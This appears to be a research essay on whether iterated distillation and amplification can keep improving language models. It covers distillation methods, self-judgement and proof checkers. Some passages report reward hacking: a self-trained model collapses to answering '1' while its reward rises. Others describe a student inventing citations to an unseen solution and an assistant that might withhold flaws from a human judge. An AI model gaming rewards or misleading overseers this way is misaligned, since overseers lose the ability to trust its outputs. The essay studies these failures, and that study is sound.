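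GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% by itself. It averaged 76.3% across 57 harnesses and reached 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 built. More sampling explains little of the gain, since only three of the 57 harnesses used voting. The better harnesses tended to answer more of the questions with ordinary code, without calling GPT-5.4-mini.

This result supports the loop less than it appears to. When GPT-5.5 writes the code, a stronger model is improving a weaker one, which can't raise performance above that of the strongest model available. The relevant case is GPT-5.4-mini building its own harness, which raised its score by 17 to 22 points. About three-fifths of that gain came from BigToM, one of the four sets of questions, where the unaided model did no better than guessing between two answers and a few rules solve nearly every question. On the set that was hardest to reduce to rules, its own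 harnesses added half a point. The labelled examples also provided an outside signal that is missing on tasks nobody can grade.

Stronger models gained less from harnesses. Those from the same five builders added 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini but 11 for Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 76.1%. In 9 of 20 comparisons, the harness lowered Gemini's score, usually on a set where it was already doing well.

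### Staying ahead of a model that has learned from it

Each round of the loop has to improve on a model that already has the last round's gains. The model that solved problems 5% of the time reached 92% with 50 attempts and a checker. If distillation preserved that whole gain, the new model would solve 92% of such problems on the first attempt, and another round could add at most eight percentage points.

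The loop can continue only by moving to harder problems. If the original model had a 0.01% chance of solving a harder problem on each attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed only 0.5% of the time, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from. If practice on the easier problems raised that chance to 1%, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. Further progress therefore depends largely on how far skill carries over from the problems a model has just mastered to slightly harder ones.

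Voting stops helping sooner. A model that has perfectly learned to give its own most common answer will give it every time, and a vote among identical answers adds nothing. In Bay and Yearick's example, the first round could take the small model from 27% to 45%, and a second round on the same problems would leave it there. The model would also lose its 88% coverage, since it would no longer produce the rarer right answers. Real training doesn't make a model this consistent, but it pushes in this direction.

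In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer but more likely to coincide, which hurts voting. On a standard mathematics test, voting among eight answers added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for models that didn't, but both groups gained a quarter of the points still available to them. A smaller gain on an old test may therefore only mean that the models had less room to improve.

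So far, newer models still benefit from larger token budgets on problems they find hard. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, and that on several benchmarks the tasks they newly solve are mostly harder ones. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete 80% of jobs that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on jobs that take about 14 hours. Older models gained less from the increase.

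This is good evidence that better models don't automatically lose the benefit of thinking for longer. It is weaker evidence that the loop would preserve that benefit, because companies also gave the newer models more computing power, more data and other kinds of training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* offers similar evidence. In every period it covers, performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more computation scored higher at any token budget. GPT-5 also reached a ceiling on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, it solved none.

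## What a model keeps when it is trained to copy a slower, better system

The gains from amplification last only while the system uses the extra computation. The share of those gains that distillation keeps, *r* in the formula for the climb, depends on how the student learns and on what kind of advantage its teacher has.

### Four ways to train the student

The simplest method is to collect the amplified system's finished answers and train the student to predict them one token at a time. Training needs a *loss*, a number that gets smaller as the student improves. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, use one of this form:

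```
L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the teacher's answer, y_t is the token at position *t*, and y_<t is everything before it. θ stands for the student's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(…) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum Σ runs over every position. A token the student assigned 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it assigned 1% adds about 4.6, so the tokens with low probability influence training most.

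What the student learns depends on what *y* contains. If *y* includes the teacher's whole chain of thought, the student learns to reason at the same length, though it can still improve because the amplified system may have kept only the best of many attempts. If *y* is only the conclusion, the student has to find a quick way of reaching it. Ord's version of the loop needs this harder kind of learning.

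Copying also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution doesn't contain that step, so it can't show how to continue from it. If the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps is roughly εT²/2. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about five bad steps, compared with 0.1 for a student that recovers immediately.

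Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student writes the text and the amplified system only judges it, but one score for a whole attempt contains very little information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that a standard algorithm, GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. If all the attempts at a question fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

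*On-policy distillation* gives much more detailed feedback. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, write the loss as:

```
L(θ) = E[ Σ_t D(p_t ‖ q_t) ]
D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

At position *t* of the student's attempt, p_t(v) is the probability the student gives to token *v*, and q_t(v) is the probability the teacher gives it after reading the same text. The second sum runs over every possible token. D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens the teacher gives low probability. E means the average over questions and the student's attempts at them, and θ again stands for the student's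 adjustable numbers, which determine p_t. If the student gives "so" 80% and "but" 20%, while the teacher gives them 40% and 60%, D is about 0.33, and training raises the probability the student gives to "but".

This requires a teacher that can assign a probability to every token. A single model can do that, but a committee of copies that vote and run code has no single probability for the next token. *Self-distillation* can avoid this problem by using a copy of the student as the teacher and giving it extra text, such as an error message or a correct solution. In the loop, this text could be the committee's final answer. The loss keeps the same form, but q_t now also depends on text that the student doesn't receive.

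| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying finished answers | Teacher | Every token of the answer | No practice in recovering from mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One score per attempt | Very little information per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A better model's probabilities at every token | Needs a teacher that can score each token |
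| Self-distillation | Student | Probabilities from a copy with extra information | The teacher knows things the student won't know |

### Why some of the gain is lost

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, so a model with 50 layers can do about 50 steps in sequence before it writes its first token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, each token can build on the ones before, so the chain can be up to 500,000 steps long. No training method can fit that many dependent steps into 50 unless the problem has a shortcut.

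Many problems have a shortcut. In the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, for example, the model learned to apply a rule 63 times in a single step. Other problems seem to have no shortcut. Cryptographers have built "time-lock" puzzles on the assumption that nobody can speed up a long series of squarings, each followed by taking a remainder, without knowing a secret number. A network could memorise the solution to one such puzzle, but that wouldn't help with the next. So distillation can keep patterns that recur across many questions, but not work that must be redone for each one. This is probably much of why AlphaGo Zero's network was so much weaker without its search.

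A small network may also lack the capacity to reproduce what its teacher does. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which researchers kept a student's size and training budget fixed and gave it better and better teachers. The student improved at first, but past some point a better teacher produced a worse student. More training changed which teacher was best, so size isn't the only constraint. This is a reason to run the loop in small rounds, so that the teacher is never too far ahead of the student.

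Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *r* in *HuluOPD*. They took five large models, each specialised in one kind of medical image, such as ultrasound scans or dental X-rays, and trained one small model to answer questions as all five would. The specialists averaged 77.7%. A student with 4 billion parameters rose from 58.3% to 72.9%, and one with 0.8 billion rose from 53.6% to 68.9%. Across 87 sets of questions, the larger student gained about 0.7 points for each point of its teacher's lead and the smaller one about 0.6, and neither gained anything where the teacher had no lead.

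This training did not use the correct answers, so the students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the larger student and its teacher were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 55% of the time before training and 72% of the time afterwards. The students still gained about ten times as much as they lost.

A share of 0.6 or 0.7 would be plenty for the loop. But these teachers were ahead because of specialist training, not longer thinking. A student can store the fact that a certain retinal pattern indicates diabetes, whereas an advantage that comes from long reasoning may be much harder to store.

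### Students that beat their teachers

A student can also end up better than everyone it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games between people. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, with no information about which moves were good. The first two both played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third did no better than the best players in its training data.

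A model trained on weak players' games can outplay them because always picking the most probable move acts as an implicit vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move in a given position may still be the most common one. A model that picks moves as often as people play them will blunder about as often as people do, but one that always picks the most probable move avoids most individual blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the players contribute equally, a perfect imitator that doesn't favour the more probable moves can't beat the best of them. The improvement in the chess models came mainly from a few critical positions.

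The third model probably failed because its players made less varied choices. The researchers found that variety in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. They also warned that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts right, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

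When nonexperts share a misconception, voting no longer works. The student can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on a subject then comes from those who understand it. Abreu and colleagues describe a third route, in which the student combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows that town's mayor, the student may be able to name the mayor of the person's birthplace.

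Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers is unlikely to help iterated distillation and amplification much. Combining knowledge is more promising, because a new combination can lead to others.

Another way to beat a teacher is to copy only what the teacher has recently learned. Feng and colleagues started with a student that solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its teacher was a much smaller model that had reached 51.3% through reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation dragged the student down to about 50%. The researchers then compared the small model before and after its reinforcement learning:

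```
Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)
```

Δ is positive for an answer *y* that reinforcement learning made more likely, and negative for one that it made less likely. Using Δ as the student's reward raised the student's score to 63.1%, far above the teacher's. The subtraction removes the small model's own limitations and leaves the direction in which training changed it. Developers could therefore do the compute-intensive trial and error with a small model and use the result to train a stronger one. The small model still learned from problems with known answers, though, so this method gets more use out of an outside check but still needs one.

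### Faster learning with extra information

Hübotter and colleagues let a model learn from explanations of its own failures. If its program crashes with a division-by-zero error, for example, a copy of the model rereads the program along with the error message. The copy's probabilities change almost only at the few tokens that caused the error, and the original model learns from those changes. When there are no such messages, the copy gets one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question instead.

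On a programming benchmark, this method, SDPO, scored 48.8%, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, against 66.6%. In chemistry, five hours of training raised the model Qwen3-8B from 41.2% to 80.9% with SDPO and to 74.5% with GRPO, but GRPO did better in biology. SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter.

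He and colleagues split the process into two phases, which makes it easier to see where the gain comes from. They first trained a model on 6,000 examples, each containing its own attempt, feedback on whether the attempt was right, and its own correct revision. They then used the improved reviser to teach the model to make better first attempts. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics and programming tests.

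| Model | Before training | After learning to revise | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.8% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 50.3% | 51.5% |

Most of the improvement came in the first phase, which also made the answers much longer because the model often stopped to revise its work. Distillation improved accuracy less but cut the length by about half. This is very close to what the loop requires, since the student does better than its slower predecessor while writing less. When the researchers replaced the teacher with the newly trained model and continued, the scores rose again.

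Both studies depended on an outside check to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also mostly avoided "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, even though the loop would matter most for those models.

### Models that stopped checking their work

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried self-distillation on five thinking models. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself that could see a full solution. All five got worse on average across three sets of hard competition problems.

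| Thinking model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The largest drop is 17% of the original score, and the smallest could be due to chance. Training hurt the models mainly when they had many tokens to think with. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they generally scored lower and gave much shorter answers.

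The problem seems to be the teacher's extra knowledge rather than the length of the training attempts, which the researchers cut off at 4,096 tokens. Under the same limit, the smallest model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from the larger Qwen3-8B, but fell to 35.0% when Qwen3-8B could also see the solution. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the whole solution.

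A teacher that already has the solution rarely needs words such as "wait" or "maybe", so it gives them low probabilities. Kaur and colleagues found this even in an attempt that was heading for a wrong answer, where the student needed to reconsider. After training, the students used fewer words that signal checking, backtracking or doubt, even after accounting for their shorter answers. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this caused the drop in accuracy.

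Kim, Luo and colleagues had already run a simpler test in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter thinking model on 800 of its own correct answers, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. They then trained the original model on 800 correct answers that it had written while it could see the solution. These averaged about 2,000 tokens, and the score fell to 20.2%. Because all the answers were correct, checking the training data for errors wouldn't have prevented the larger drop.

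This experiment comes closest to Ord's plan of training a model to reach the same conclusions with much less reasoning, and the result is discouraging. But it doesn't quite test that plan, because the model produced the short answers by copying from a solution and leaving out the search, rather than by compressing a successful search. The student therefore learned to sound certain without learning how to find the answer. A fairer test would use short answers that the model could have reached without help.

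Kim and colleagues also tried to establish the cause by running ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten words that express doubt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is better evidence than a correlation, but penalising common words could also disrupt a model's reasoning in other ways.

They attribute SDPO's success in chemistry to the similarity of the questions. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the test used the same types. In mathematics, the model trained on 14,000 different problems and was then tested on unfamiliar ones. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its score on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO. This may be because confident shortcuts that work on familiar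 questions leave out the doubt that is useful on new ones. If so, the method is least reliable on problems harder than those the model has seen before, which are the problems every round of the loop has to take it to.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, repeated the experiment and found another problem. Their Qwen3-4B student's score fell from 59.4% to 52.5%, and the share of its answers that cited a reference solution rose from 14% to 67%. The student had no such solution. It had learned from its teacher to write phrases like "the example solution uses" and was inventing support for its own steps.

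Their figures also count against the simplest version of the lost-doubt explanation, that accuracy falls because the model expresses doubt less often. The student used 13.7 words of hesitation per 1,000 tokens before training and 13.9 after, and the other two models they tested showed only slight declines. Perhaps the student still writes "wait" but no longer does anything useful afterwards, or perhaps the invented citations account for more of the lost accuracy.

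Chen and colleagues adjusted the teacher's internal activity to make it cite the solution less and reconsider more. The Qwen3-4B student then scored 61.1% and cited unseen solutions no more often than the original model. The larger Qwen model finished 0.8 points above its starting score, and the OLMo model finished 0.6 points below. On 90 problems with four answers each, differences this small could be due to chance. The adjustment clearly prevents most of the harm, but the results don't yet show that thinking models gain much from a teacher that has the solution.

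### Better answers or longer ones?

In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning had helped language models mostly by teaching them to use longer reasoning. In one early example, a reasoning model could make good use of a chain of thought about 30 times longer than before. It also did better at the old length, but this accounted for much less of the improvement.

Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI had published for its model o1. On competition mathematics, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for training was half as steep on these logarithmic charts, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as three times as much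 reasoning. Later models roughly fitted this rule; for example, OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on software and science tests.

If this rule applied to the loop, distillation would require an extremely large amount of training. Suppose amplification lets a model reason for 100 times longer. To get the same accuracy at the original length, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A second round of the same size would multiply that by another 10,000. Using smaller rounds wouldn't help, because the factors multiply, so the total increase in training would still be the square of the total saving in reasoning.

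The rule is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to assume how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had received. The training also rewarded correct answers, not short ones, so the rule may understate what developers could achieve if they tried to compress a model's reasoning. Ord also concluded that the easy gains from reinforcement learning were nearly exhausted and that AI progress would slow. One reader objected that ordinary training on text was still producing gains, because GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a software benchmark. Progress since then has been very fast, so Ord's forecast looks too pessimistic, but the comparison between training and reasoning doesn't depend on that forecast.

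The newer experiments suggest the exchange rate isn't fixed. Ord attributed the poor return to how little a model learns from a single score at the end of a long attempt. SDPO and *Self-Distillation Zero* give feedback on every token, and both produced more accurate answers with fewer tokens. So far, they have worked with models that didn't already depend on very long reasoning, or on narrow sets of questions. For thinking models on unfamiliar mathematics, similar methods have mostly removed reasoning the models still needed.

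The loop could still work without making answers shorter if each new model did better than the last with the same amount of reasoning, so that amplification started from a higher level. The student that learned from Qwen3-8B without a solution did improve in this way. Its teacher scored 63.5% on the same problems, 26 points above the student's starting score. The student gained two of those points, so *r* was about 0.08, far below the 0.6 or 0.7 in the medical experiment. The student made a single pass through 15,000 problems with short attempts, so it might well keep more of the teacher's advantage with longer training.

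## Judging answers when no correct answer is available

A model that is right 30% of the time and trains on all of its own answers will mostly learn to be right 30% of the time. For the next model to improve, training has to favour good answers over bad ones, so each round needs a way to rank them.

Christiano's version partly avoids the need to score answers, because the model copies whatever a person puts together from the answers to smaller questions. Someone still needs a way to notice when the combined answer is worse than the one the model would have given by answering the whole question directly, as happened when GPT-5.2 chose how to split up mathematics problems.

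### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or test suite | Whether every step of a proof follows, or whether code passes its tests | Most work has no such program |
| Person | Whether an answer looks good to someone who understands it | Slow, inconsistent, and weak on work beyond that person's understanding |
| Person with AI help | Whether a flaw that the assistant points out is real | Depends on which flaws the assistant raises |
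| The model itself | Whether an answer looks right to the model that wrote it | The judge has the same blind spots as the writer |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Those rules stay the same as the model improves, so a training loop can keep using the checker far past human level. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Test suites are less reliable because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

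With an AI assistant's help, a person can judge answers they couldn't judge alone, because confirming a flaw often takes less skill than finding it. The assistant might report that clause 14 of a contract contradicts clause 3, and the person can then read both clauses to check. This works only if the assistant points out the flaws that matter, and it might miss them or deliberately withhold them.

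The most ambitious versions of the loop rely on the model's own judgement because it is available on every question, takes few resources to obtain, and may improve as the model does.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-judgement can help if a model recognises good answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something they could measure. A model answers each question many times, rates its own answers and keeps the ones it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the difference in quality between the answers it keeps and all the answers it wrote:

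```
gap(f, g) = J( f[w(u_g)] ) − J(f)
```

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* is the model that judges them. J is the average true quality of a set of answers, such as the share that are correct. u_g is the judge's score for an answer, and *w* turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". f[w(u_g)] is *f*'s answers after the judge has filtered them. In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model.

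Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. It keeps 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. About 71% of the kept answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is about 11 points. If the next model learns from the kept answers and distillation loses 3 points, the round gains about 8 points.

Whether another round helps depends on why the 20 wrong answers passed. If the ratings were partly luck, any wrong answer might have had a 50% chance of passing and any right one an 83% chance. A second round of filtering and perfect copying would then raise accuracy to 81%, and a third to 87%. But if those 20 answers passed because they contain mistakes that the model can't detect, a second round would add nothing. The new model would make only mistakes of that kind, its own check would pass them all, and the gap would be zero. The new model would also no longer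 give the 10 right answers that its predecessor wrongly rejected.

Real models seem closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on school mathematics problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to write answers in the required format.

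Single attempts became more accurate over these rounds, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones. The models were also generous when scoring their own answers from 1 to 10, and the score they gave most often was 10.

Whether there is a gap to begin with depends on both the task and the model:

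- **Trivia.** The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of factual questions correctly, but filtering added at most 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.
- **Sudoku.** On small 4-by-4 puzzles, the same model was right 9% of the time and filtering added 17 points. Models of 7 billion parameters or fewer in that family gained essentially nothing, although checking a finished sudoku is easy for a person.
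- **Mathematics.** Several small models, including Llama-2 7B, had no gap under nearly any method of self-checking, even though they solved some of the problems.

With some checking methods, larger models closed a greater share of the distance to a perfect score. Combining methods also helped. When the largest Qwen-2 model kept only answers that passed three checks, its gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

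These experiments used 2024 models that could write at most 512 tokens and judged each answer once. A current model that checks its work at length may well have a larger gap, and that gap might take more than three rounds to close. But a longer check helps only if it finds mistakes the model would otherwise leave in its answer.

Song and colleagues also had models judge one another. When the judge stayed the same, the gap shrank as the writing model became more capable, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. The same is probably true of human judges. A person who can reliably improve this year's model may do little to improve a much better one, even if they judge just as carefully.

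### Training a model to agree with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a loop of this kind for much longer. Their method, self-rewarded training (SRT), judges answers by vote and never uses the real answers. At each step, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. The most common final answer to a problem counted as correct, and reinforcement learning rewarded every attempt that reached it. If 14 of the 32 attempts gave 204 and 10 gave 198, the 14 received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

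At first this worked well. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At its best, it scored about twice as high as before training. For two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the real answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. On this set, the model's test score rose quickly and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the score that training with real answers eventually achieved. It then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a short run of meaningless text followed by the number 1.

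The reward explains both the rise and the collapse. Early on, training raises the model's average score towards the score of a vote among its answers, but it also entrenches wrong answers on problems where they are the most common. Once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, the model has nothing more to learn from it.

On the hard problems, however, the model still gave different answers to the same question, so its reward could still rise. It could make its answers agree by solving the problems or by ignoring the question and always answering 1. Always answering 1 gets the highest possible reward on every problem. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump just as the test scores fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was improving the model.

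A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The original model collapsed on one of the easier sets as well when training continued for more than two passes through it. Three remedies helped:

- **Stopping early.** Test scores peaked at about the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop. Setting aside 1% of DAPO worked well.
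- **Freezing the votes.** The researchers took a vote among the original model's answers before training and used those results throughout. Always answering 1 no longer paid, and the model did about as well as SRT had at its peak without collapsing.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented a collapse during three passes through the data. The model soon agreed with itself about 90% of the time, which left it little to gain by cheating but also little to learn.

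The model learned no more from updated votes than from frozen ones, and updating the votes made the collapse possible. This counts against the loop, which is supposed to keep improving the model because the judge improves along with it.

SRT is an extreme case because its judge checks only the final answer. A judge that checked the whole response would have rejected meaningless text followed by a 1. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against rewarding agreement alone and weaker evidence against self-judgement in general. Still, any judge with a consistent weakness rewards answers that exploit it, and longer training gives the model more chances to find such answers.

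### What models have proved with a proof checker

When a program checks each proof, the model can't earn a reward by agreeing with itself, and AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In October 2025, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of a set of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level.

Models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No referee could read that much, but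 a proof checker lets people trust an argument that none of them has read in full. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, covered far more problems. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 of them, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People had to judge the other 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

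These results show how much a model can do where a reliable check exists, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used iterated distillation and amplification. The accounts of the proofs only describe how people used the models. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, for example, and OpenAI's model mostly worked from one prompt. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That description would fit many rounds of amplification and distillation, but it would fit training a larger model on more problems equally well.

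### Can models judge research proposals?

No program can check which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

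The researchers weren't very reliable judges either. Before discussion, colleagues agreed with a researcher's preference only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% on the 92 clearest pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

Even that 60% could be mostly luck. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score 5 points above or below 50%. The test covered 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence of some real skill. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang found that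 two newer models also scored near chance, and one scored below it. So scores on this test didn't visibly improve during several months of very fast progress elsewhere.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that the test gave everyone too little to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. A deeper limitation is that the "correct" answer is one researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would produce useful results. A model could in principle have better judgement than the researchers and still score badly.

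Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

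Mistakes like these matter more to the loop than the 60% does. If the errors were independent, taking the majority of many judgements would make up for the low accuracy of each one. But repeating the judgement doesn't remove a consistent preference for proposals that echo the question, and a model trained on those judgements would learn to write such proposals.

Other tests have shown similar instability. In October 2026, Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reported that small changes to the evaluation setup could produce very different verdicts.

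### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The two percentages measure different things, but the model clearly had much further to go on Epoch's work than on mathematics with definite answers.

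Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

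They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This result is the most relevant to self-judgement, because a loop that ranked answers this way would discard the better examples and train on the worse ones.

The scores are less discouraging. Fable's average rose by about 17 points from one version to the next, if the two rounds are comparable. Models can evidently get much better at work that no program grades, whether through human feedback, skills carried over from other training, or something else. A model can also fall short of Epoch's standard on every task and still be very useful, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

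### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

Ord suggested that the loop might work in mathematics and coding but not in other fields, which would produce superhuman ability in several areas but not in all. *AI 2027* assumes that models will become good enough at judging open-ended work for the loop to spread. In the scenario, once AI has taken over coding, the fictional company uses it to build training exercises for the skills that are still weak. About a thousand copies of the model work together on a set of research challenges, and "the more impressive it is, the higher your score". These exercises still need a good judge to decide how impressive the research is.

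The scenario's approach looks more promising where research results can be scored numerically. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model being tested planned each experiment, another model wrote and ran the code, and the first model used the results to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score, and the expert used about 2.3 times as much computing power (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way.

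AI safety research shows the same contrast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks can measure. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. In the same month, *TASTE* found that models could hardly tell which safety proposals experts would prefer.

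TasteVal and the benchmarks for safety problems left the choice of problem to people. Choosing the problem is a large part of research, and the evidence on how well models do it is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

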